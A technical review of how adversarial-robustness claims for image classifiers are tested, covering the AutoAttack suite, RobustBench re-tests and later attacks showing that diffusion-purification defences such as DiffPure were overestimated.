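Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 )

Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits prevents the loss from getting stuck at −1 when the target is in third place. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and nine of 999 on ImageNet.

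Croce and Hein compared the targeted attack with the untargeted version on the 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, and the targeted attack gave lower accuracy on 35 of them. On one network, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, because it had nine runs of 100 steps and the untargeted version had five runs. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger despite having fewer runs.

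### How much the loss matters

Mądry and colleagues had compared cross-entropy with the margin loss on two networks and found cross-entropy slightly more effective. Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, adding the DLR loss. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. The version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often did best. The table gives the average robust accuracy under this version and under Auto-PGD.

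| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 points, while automatic step sizes lowered it by only one or two. Three of the 43 networks account for about three quarters of that 4.4-point drop. On the most extreme of them, robust accuracy under fixed-step PGD was 85.72% with cross-entropy and 0.53% with the margin loss. Across the other 40, the average difference is little more than a point. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on 17 of the 43, including Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 44.81% with cross-entropy, 45.77% with the margin loss and 46.30% with DLR. The choice of loss therefore makes little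 difference on most adversarially trained networks but determines the result on a few, and an evaluator can't know in advance whether a new defence will produce one of those few.

The DLR loss protects against the worst cases more than it improves on the margin loss in general. With fixed steps, the two losses perform nearly equally on average. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

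Auto-PGD, which sets its step size automatically, sometimes did worse than PGD with a fixed step. Where the gap was clear, the best fixed step was usually 2ε, which is far too large for most networks. Steps that large amount to a random search with some guidance from the gradient, and their success suggests that the defence has made the loss surface too rough for gradient ascent. On one of these networks, robust accuracy was 61.03% under cross-entropy PGD with steps of 2ε, 67.77% under Auto-PGD and 26.93% under the full AutoAttack suite.

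### Two attacks of a different kind

The remaining attacks are included to break images that both versions of Auto-PGD fail to break. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary attack, is a minimum-norm attack like Carlini-Wagner, but it has no weight c to tune. It treats the network as linear around the current point and calculates where the nearest decision boundary would then lie. Suppose the true class leads the target by 3, and the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixels has absolute values that add up to 120. If the network were linear, changing every pixel by 3/120, or 0.025, would close the gap. FAB moves to that point, recalculates, and repeats, with a pull back towards the original image. The image counts as broken if the smallest change FAB finds is within ε. A change of 0.025 is about 6.4/255, so it would be within an ε of 8/255.

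The untargeted version of FAB needs a separate gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computing time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The suite therefore uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time, again with nine targets.

Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, so masked gradients have no effect on it. It picks a square at a random position, shifts the colours inside it up or down to the edge of the ball, and keeps the change only if the scores move towards an error. The squares start out covering most of the image and shrink as the search goes on.

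The next table gives each attack's settings and its results on the 49 networks. The last column gives the most points by which the attack trailed the best single attack on the same network.

| Attack | Budget per image | Networks where it alone beat the published figure | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 45 | under 12 points |
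| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

The targeted DLR version of Auto-PGD would be the best choice for an evaluator who could run only one of these attacks, because each of the other three fails badly on at least one network. Those three include Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the attack closest to what most papers had been using.

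Square Attack has the lowest count, but it was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. Even well-tuned gradient attacks can thus miss errors on a network widely considered robust.

### Counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds

The suite combines its attacks image by image. Suppose a network classifies 100 test images correctly. One attack breaks 40 of them and another breaks 38, including 30 that the first also breaks. Together they break 40 + 38 − 30 = 48 images, so the robust accuracy is 52%. Reporting only the lower of the two accuracy scores would give 60%.

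On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the attacks mostly break the same images, so combining them gains little. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy is 44.28% under the best single attack and 44.04% under the full suite. The gain is larger when the attacks fail on different images. For one defence by Wang and Zhang, accuracy is 33.61% under targeted DLR, 31.19% under FAB and 29.35% under the full suite.

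### The 49 networks

Croce and Hein tested 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness and 6 trained for L2, all with deterministic outputs and most from papers at leading conferences. They used the original weights when available and retrained a few networks from released code. AutoAttack's result was below the published figure for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8, and the median drop was 3.9 points. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

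The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. A careful evaluation with PGD can therefore match AutoAttack, but it takes much more computation.

Three CIFAR-10 defences show how differently the component attacks can behave. All figures are percentages.

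| Defence | Clean | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Pang and colleagues trained this network with a replacement for cross-entropy and without adversarial training. An evaluator using only cross-entropy PGD would have credited it with nearly 90% robust accuracy, far above any real defence of the time, when it had none. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4%, so they had used a stronger attack than cross-entropy Auto-PGD, but it was still too weak. Another network from the same paper, which did use adversarial training, kept 43.48% robust accuracy, against a published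 55.0%.

Atzmon and colleagues' network is the level-set defence from the earlier comparison of losses, where the results from the two versions of Auto-PGD differ by 38.5 points. Its published figure was only about three points too high. The cross-entropy result is therefore better evidence of a problem with that loss than of a problem with the original evaluation.

Xiao and colleagues' defence, k-winners-take-all, makes the network's output jump as the image changes. FAB, which relies on a linear approximation of the decision boundary, broke no images. Square Attack, which uses random search, did best. When Croce and Hein gave it 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack's figure of 18.50% was therefore about ten points too high because of its fixed budget.

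The re-test also changed the ranking. In the published figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the most robust networks were Zhang and Xu's at 68.7% and Wang and Zhang's at 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, their robust accuracy fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. Carmon and colleagues' network, adversarially trained with additional data, now ranked first at 59.53%. Anyone who used the published figures to choose a method to build on would probably have picked one that was worse than plain adversarial training.

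One MNIST network came with a proof from its designers that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within that 0.64-point range. The published accuracy under attack, 96.38%, was therefore at least 2.4 points too high.

### Randomised defences

A randomised defence gives different outputs for the same image, so an attack that works once may fail on the next run. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for such defences. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at every step, and Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops at or just past the decision boundary, where a little randomness is enough to restore the right label.

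The adapted suite measured accuracy below the published figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. One defence's accuracy fell from the published 52.8% to 26.3%. Here cross-entropy was the most effective loss. It keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the label has changed, so the error is more likely to persist despite the randomness. The suite includes two losses partly because no single loss is best for every defence.

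### Where the suite replaces Carlini-Wagner

AutoAttack covers the two most useful features of the Carlini-Wagner attack, though it doesn't include the attack itself. Its DLR loss works on logits, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the softmax saturates, and FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error. A separate row for Carlini-Wagner therefore adds little to a table that already reports AutoAttack. PGD and Carlini-Wagner can't replace AutoAttack, because neither has anything like Square Attack for cases where gradients are useless.

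All four attacks in AutoAttack change pixel values within an Lp ball. None of them rotates, shifts or bends the image, so a high AutoAttack score at 8/255 does not measure robustness to spatial changes, and running the suite for longer would not change that.

The suite also runs the same attacks on every network, whatever the defence. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the ultimate attack. Anyone proposing a defence still has to write adaptive attacks, because some defences, such as those that clean the image with a diffusion model, can look more robust than they are under a fixed suite.

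### RobustBench

A standard test lets researchers compare defences from different papers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks networks by dataset and threat model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes it as covering more than 120 networks. For each network, the leaderboard gives the AutoAttack result and the lowest known accuracy under any attack. The second figure lets someone with a better attack correct a score without changing the standard test.

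The top CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 rose from 59.53% in Croce and Hein's original comparison to 66.58% in January 2022. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, lists the networks then in first place and re-tests them with a shortened version of AutoAttack.

| Dataset and L-infinity limit | First on RobustBench | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy in Wang's re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 74.1% |
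| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 73.6% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu and colleagues | 78.5% | 58.3% |

Wang estimates that these results are about half a point above the leaderboard's. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on roughly a quarter of the test images, at a perturbation radius too small for people to notice. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to Wang.

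### Letting a program choose the attacks

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. Liu and colleagues wrote AutoAE to see whether a program could assemble a better suite. It starts with an empty suite and, in each round, picks an attack from a pool of candidates and sets its number of steps, choosing the combination that breaks the most additional images per step.

Suppose one candidate attack breaks 40 of 100 images in 32 steps and another breaks 45 in 63 steps. The first breaks 1.25 images per step and the second 0.71, so AutoAE picks the first. In the next round, only the 60 surviving images count. If the 63-step attack breaks 6 of them and a third attack breaks 4 in 32 steps, AutoAE adds the third, because it breaks 0.125 images per step and the 63-step attack breaks 0.095. AutoAE stops when no candidate breaks any more images or the budget runs out.

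This greedy procedure guarantees that the suite reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any combination from the same pool could achieve in the same number of steps, on the images and network used to build it. The guarantee does not cover other networks, so Liu and colleagues tested those experimentally. They built one suite for L-infinity and one for L2, each with at most 1,000 steps, using two older adversarially trained networks that ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. The pool included both versions of Auto-PGD, FAB, Carlini-Wagner and, for L2, DDN. They then ran the suites unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench networks.

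In 29 of the 45 cases, the new suites found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before. In 26 of these the reduction was less than half a percentage point. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, for example, robust accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 66.58% to 66.53%. The other three reductions were 0.60 and 1.44 points on two ImageNet networks and 3.28 points on an L2 network, which went from 67.68% to 64.40%. For adversarially trained networks, then, AutoAttack's scores are close to the lowest that attacks of this family can reach, and AutoAE's practical advantage is that it gets there in fewer steps.

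One result doesn't fit this picture. Liu and colleagues also built an attack suite specifically for that leading CIFAR-10 network, and report that it cut accuracy from 66.53% to 46.3%. The suite combined cross-entropy Auto-PGD, FAB, Carlini-Wagner and multi-target PGD, for 664 steps in total. These are familiar attacks with ordinary budgets, and it is hard to see how choosing their step counts for one network could uncover errors on another fifth of the test set. If the figure were right, the whole leaderboard would be in doubt. Liu and colleagues give it only a few sentences and no breakdown by attack, so it needs independent confirmation.

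### Shortened versions of the suite

AutoAttack runs 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries on each image that survives all its attacks, and on a robust network most images survive. Because the networks now at the top of the leaderboard are large, some researchers shorten the suite. Wang, who worked with a single consumer graphics card, left out FAB, ran Auto-PGD for 40 steps instead of 100, and used a quarter of the test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first two changes follow Bartoldson and colleagues.

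Wang dropped FAB, saying it is much less effective than the other attacks and did not threaten the networks in question. The 2020 re-test mostly supports this for adversarially trained networks. For the top ten networks in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 table, robust accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 points higher under FAB than under targeted DLR. But FAB was the strongest single attack on five other CIFAR-10 defences, including two whose published figures were about 30 and 40 points too high. Leaving out FAB is therefore safer when re-testing a familiar type of network than when testing a new type of defence.

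Wang defends the shorter runs by arguing that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within the first few steps, and that more steps rarely change the result for the others. The logit-pairing defences are a counterexample, since they failed only after hundreds of steps, but they had a rougher loss surface than the networks on today's leaderboard. Wang acknowledges that the shorter runs miss some borderline images, which accounts for the half-point difference from the official scores.

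Using fewer images also makes the scores noisier. With 2,500 images and a robust accuracy of 74%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so chance could reverse the order of two networks half a point apart. In Wang's re-test on 5,000 ImageNet images, the network ranked sixth on RobustBench scores 58.5%, slightly ahead of the first-ranked network's 58.3%. Comparing two versions of a network on the same images removes some of this noise, but Wang's smallest reported improvement for CIFAR-100, 0.4 points, is a difference of ten of the 2,500 images.

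Wang was also testing a new defence, which adds a second classifier on top of an existing robust network. The second classifier depends on which label the original one ranks first, so its output can jump when that label changes, which makes gradient attacks on the combined system unreliable. Wang therefore ran Auto-PGD against the original classifier and against a smoothed version of the new one, tried the resulting examples on the real system, and added Square Attack. This is the kind of adaptive test recommended in the 2019 checklist. However, the final score is defined as the minimum accuracy across the attacks. Taken literally, that is the 60% in the earlier example rather than the 52%, and it would make the new defence look somewhat better than the suite's usual counting rule would.

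### The usual table in 2026

Many papers still report the older attacks next to AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new training method with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, all under L-infinity limits. Its Carlini-Wagner figures probably come from the PGD hybrid, although the paper gives the original L2 formula. Its main claim for CIFAR-10 is based on the AutoAttack score, which is 54.56% for the new method and 53.10% for its predecessor.

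Luo and colleagues also use ten-step PGD to measure how much robust accuracy drops from the training images to the test images, a sign of overfitting. They report a drop of 2.86 points for the new method and 3.51 for the old one. Running the full suite on 50,000 training images would take a lot of computing time, and a weaker attack is acceptable for comparing two sets of images on the same network.

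## Diffusion purification and the limits of a fixed attack suite

Diffusion purification is a defence that cleans an image with a generative model before passing it to the classifier. In 2022, its best-known version, DiffPure, had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size at the time. Later tests at the same radius measured DiffPure's accuracy at below 50%, and below 20% against an attacker who can submit an image ten times. The original test overestimated DiffPure's robustness partly because of the gradients supplied to AutoAttack and partly because of the attack suite itself.

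### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images a little at a time, and it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model to remove adversarial changes from images. Their method, DiffPure, processes each input image x in three steps.

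1. Add random noise ε: x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The time t\* sets how much, and α shrinks as t\* grows.
2. Run the diffusion model from t\* back to 0. Each small step removes some noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1, where 1 would be pure noise, and then denoise in 100 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.9, so each pixel keeps about 95% of its value and receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the models' scale of −1 to 1. An adversarial change of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times larger than the change it has to mask.

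Nie and colleagues proved that clean and adversarial images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But too much noise destroys the object in the picture, so the diffusion time t\*, which sets the amount of noise, has to be a compromise.

DiffPure works with an existing classifier, without retraining, and isn't specific to one kind of attack. In a comparison on a smaller classifier, it kept 70.0% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and 70.9% at an L2 radius of 1, compared with 49.0% and 19.2% for a network adversarially trained for L-infinity. However, purification is slow, and Nie and colleagues considered it unsuitable for real-time use.

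### Why an attacker struggles to get a gradient

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through the whole pipeline, including all 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim, who later re-tested DiffPure, could fit only 20 steps on a 40-gigabyte graphics card.

Randomness adds to the computation an attack needs, because each run uses different noise and a gradient from one run applies only to that run. Nie and colleagues therefore averaged gradients over 20 runs. A 100-step attack on one image then takes 200,000 forward passes through the diffusion model (100 attack steps × 20 runs × 100 passes per run), plus the backward passes. This is why they measured robust accuracy on 512 images instead of the full test set of 10,000.

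"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" gets around the memory limit with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. The method reconstructs the intermediate images along the way, so the computer doesn't have to store them. The gradient would be correct in exact arithmetic, but a numerical solver takes finite steps, and its errors can accumulate.

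Nie and colleagues tested a variant that added no fresh randomness during denoising, and the results could have raised doubt about their defence's measured robustness. The variant was slightly more accurate on clean images, at 90.79% against 89.02%, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%. They suggested that determinism makes the defence more vulnerable. Alternatively, the randomness in the standard version may have raised its measured robust accuracy by making the attack's gradients too noisy to follow.

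### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Both obstacles were known from the ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. They call gradient masking that follows from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients come from steps without a useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros. The slope between them is zero, although a larger change in the pixel value would alter the code.

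The remedy, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), substitutes a smooth function for that step, but only when computing the gradient. If a filter g returns roughly the image it was given, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in thermometer encoding with a ramp. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker was then fooling a different network.

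For stochastic gradients, caused by randomness at test time, the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging that AutoAttack also uses on randomised defences. If t is a random transformation of the image, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from N draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/N) · Σₙ ∇ₓ f(tₙ(x))

Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 1 in three random draws out of four and lowers it by 5 in the fourth. An attacker who uses a single draw will usually brighten the pixel, but darkening it is better because brightening changes the loss by −0.5 on average. The attacker can estimate this average from N draws. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

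When a long loop of computations, g, makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating g by searching only among images that g leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), and optimises z. If no such h is available, the attacker can use BPDA to skip g in the backward pass.

The table gives the results for the nine defences. The accuracies come from different datasets and radii, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

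| Defence | Obstacle | How the attack handled it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Jumps | BPDA with a ramp | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Jumps, and in some cases randomness | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Grouped with shattered gradients | High-confidence examples made without regard to the detector | 5% |
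| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | EOT with 10 draws | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long chain | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long chain | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | Ordinary iterative attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | Ordinary iterative attack | 15% |

Several designers had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as impractical. The team that proposed random resizing called an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack left the defense with 32.8% accuracy. Expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack of the kind they had dismissed, reduced it to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked in ten out of ten trials.

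PixelDefend is the closest forerunner of DiffPure. It used an older type of generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255, and dismissed attacks through the whole pipeline as impractical because of vanishing gradients and computing time. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

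Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generator, was partly successful. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would have passed to the classifier unchanged. Defense-GAN gave some protection because its search for the nearest output is imperfect.

When Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with BPDA and EOT together, it kept 81.40% accuracy, more than under AutoAttack, even though an evaluator might expect the pair to handle DiffPure's long chain of steps and its randomness. BPDA with the identity function computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, so the attacker can't learn how to change the purifier's output.

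### Approximate gradients through fewer steps

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) changed how the attack obtains its gradient. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so Lee and Kim attacked a shortened "surrogate" chain that was small enough for ordinary backpropagation. They then tested the resulting images on the full defence. They used PGD with 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws.

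DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. The surrogate only approximates the real pipeline, but its gradient is correct for its own chain. Its shorter chain involves fewer random choices, which may also have helped the attack.

Lee and Kim found cleaner evidence against the adjoint method by testing a different defence, SODEF, which adds a differential equation to a classifier. They had enough memory to backpropagate directly through all of it. SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with direct gradients. The classifier without SODEF scored 53.69%, so the direct gradients showed that SODEF lowered accuracy by about four points, rather than raising it by about four as the adjoint gradients had suggested.

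Even with better gradients from the surrogate, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD did. AutoAttack had exposed many weak PGD evaluations, but here it was the weaker attack. The choice of attack therefore decides which type of defence comes out ahead. Lee and Kim built a purification defence that purifies each image eight times and averages over ten runs. The table compares it with DiffPure and an adversarially trained network, all with classifiers of the same size.

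| Defence | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.38% | 66.01% |
| DiffPure | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purification | 70.47% | 55.82% |

The new purification method leads by seven points under AutoAttack alone, but adversarial training leads by more than seven when we take the lower figure in each row. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the purification method kept a small lead under PGD, with 42.15% against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

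Weak attacks can also mislead a designer about which parts of a defence are useful. GDMP, another purification method, guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input image. Under BPDA, accuracy was about 75% with or without guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, it was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one form of it and 6.88% with another. The guidance that best preserved the image seems to have also kept the adversarial perturbation.

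In Lee and Kim's tests, adding a purifier lowered one adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported that purification and adversarial training work better together.

### Exact gradients and repeated tries

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, computed the gradient of the full denoising chain using checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate image from each step. The backward pass recomputes one step at a time from its stored image, differentiates it, and discards the values computed for that step before moving to the next. This takes more computing time but avoids both the adjoint method's reconstruction and the surrogate's approximation.

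Kassis and colleagues report faults in all earlier implementations of checkpointing by other groups. One fault arises when the solver and the checkpointing code store the time in different number formats, so their rounding errors differ slightly at each step. On a test image at DiffPure's normal setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. Another fault affected defences like GDMP, in which the guidance is itself a gradient. Standard software doesn't differentiate through a gradient by default, so the attack left out one of the ways the image influences the result.

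On a test image, averaging the gradient over more draws made it steadier, up to about 64 draws. Most earlier attacks had used 10 to 20.

DiffPure's accuracy was 48.05% when the attack used exact gradients and each finished example was purified once. Kassis and colleagues present this as a large improvement over the attack by Liu and colleagues, which left accuracy at 62.11%. But the result is hard to distinguish from Lee and Kim's 46.84% with a smaller classifier and 51.13% with a larger one, because the standard error with 256 test images is about three points. Exact gradients did reduce the number of attack steps, from Lee and Kim's 200 to 10.

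The larger drop came from changing how failures are counted. DiffPure's answer varies from run to run, so each adversarial image has some probability of causing an error, and its measured robustness depends on the counting rule. If that probability is 30%, a single run classifies the image correctly 70% of the time, but the chance that ten runs are all correct is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the defence instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the wrong label wins about 5% of the time.

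| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Image counts as robust if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One run is correct | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim: AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | One run is correct | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, surrogate gradients | One run is correct | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues: AutoAttack, exact gradients, 10 steps | One run is correct | 48.05% |
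| Kassis and colleagues: exact gradients, 20 steps | 20 runs on the final image are all correct | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues: AutoAttack, exact gradients, 100 steps | Ten runs are all correct at every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues: AutoAttack, exact gradients, 100 steps | The majority of ten runs is correct | 39.45% |

The right rule depends on the threat model. A spammer can send the same picture to a filter thousands of times and needs only one copy to get through, while someone trying to pass a face check may be locked out after a few failures. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that any random defence with a real chance of error will eventually fail if the attacker keeps trying. The 17.19% result fairly measures the spammer's case, but it shouldn't replace 70.64% in a table where every other defence is tested with one try.

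The majority vote is the best available version of DiffPure against repeated attempts, because an attacker gains little by resubmitting an image that most runs classify correctly. Its accuracy under attack was 39.45% with exact gradients and 72.27% with BPDA, which is good evidence of how much the gradients matter.

### A dispute about averaging

Other researchers had concluded that DiffPure needs a specially designed attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of automatic attack frameworks against purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Its attack adds a loss at each denoising step to make the denoising process deviate early.

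Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that EOT can give a poor direction because it averages over all random runs, and the gradients from hard-to-attack runs and vulnerable runs point in different directions. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs. They also point out that a single test run underestimates the risk of resubmission.

Kassis and colleagues think both designs are unnecessary. They argue that an attacker with an accurate gradient through the purifier can use it to change the purifier's output, and so make a run vulnerable even if it wasn't at first. They support this with a theorem and a re-test in which all three attacks used the same exact gradients. Under the majority vote on DiffPure, the standard attack and DiffAttack both left accuracy at 39.45%, and DiffHammer left it at 38.28%. On GDMP, the standard attack left accuracy at 16.8%, while DiffHammer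 did worse and left it at 25.39%.

The re-test supports Kassis and colleagues on the vote but is less clear when all ten runs must be correct. By that stricter measure, DiffPure's accuracy was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under the standard attack, a difference of 18 images out of 256. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but this one seems too large to dismiss so quickly. An attacker who needs only one success may well do better by concentrating on weak runs.

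However, much of DiffHammer's original advantage came from a bug. According to Kassis and colleagues, the published code stored images from one step size and then applied gradients meant for steps twice as long. With that code, the standard attack left accuracy at 36.91%, so DiffHammer's 22.66% looked like a major advance.

### Smooth changes

With majority voting, DiffPure still keeps some robustness to attacks inside the L-infinity ball. Kassis and colleagues suggest that typical attacks, like noise, change each pixel independently of its neighbours, so the purifier's own noise masks the changes. They therefore adapted a watermark-removal method that passes the image through a series of learned smoothing filters. Each pixel has its own filter, and neighbouring pixels change together.

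When DiffPure took a majority vote over 128 runs, this attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to zero. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier, accuracy was still only 0.78%.

The attack keeps the image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's features, but it has no L-infinity limit, so these results don't lower the score at 8/255. Whether the changes are invisible depends on the LPIPS threshold, which Kassis and colleagues took from earlier work and didn't test on people. The results do undermine the argument that purification, unlike adversarial training, protects against kinds of change that its designers didn't anticipate.

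### Purification after the re-tests

Researchers who work on purification have largely accepted the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) proposes a successor to DiffPure, but first re-tests the original with PGD, full gradients and many draws, and finds 45.83% robust accuracy. That is close to Lee and Kim's result, and it comes from a group with no interest in making purification look bad. *ADBM* describes reliable evaluation as computationally demanding but worthwhile. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the early gains as overestimated.

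Papers on diffusion purification have continued to report high robustness. *MimicDiffusion*, which reported more than 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. Kassis and colleagues found that the original attack had no meaningful gradient, because the image affected the output only through the guidance, which standard software doesn't differentiate. With the gradient restored, robust accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote, lower than DiffPure's. It was 2.73% when all 128 runs had to be correct, a much harder test than one with ten runs. New purification methods, such as *NADD* (2026), still appear.

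DiffPure's original score is still used as a benchmark. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a classifier from coupled oscillators that start in random states. They report 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with 20 draws, and compare this with a published 71.29% for DiffPure. This comparison calls for caution because Lee and Kim's work shows that DiffPure's true figure is at least 20 points lower, and that this family of attacks was much weaker than PGD with EOT on DiffPure.

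The new defence may still hold up. Its computation has only three blocks of three steps each, so an attacker can differentiate it directly. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, Square Attack, and transfer attacks. But their PGD averaged over only five draws, so an independent test with 64 or more would be a better basis for comparing the defence with adversarial training.

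### Can adaptive attacks be standardised?

Researchers had been told for years to design attacks around the defence being tested, and many had tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence.

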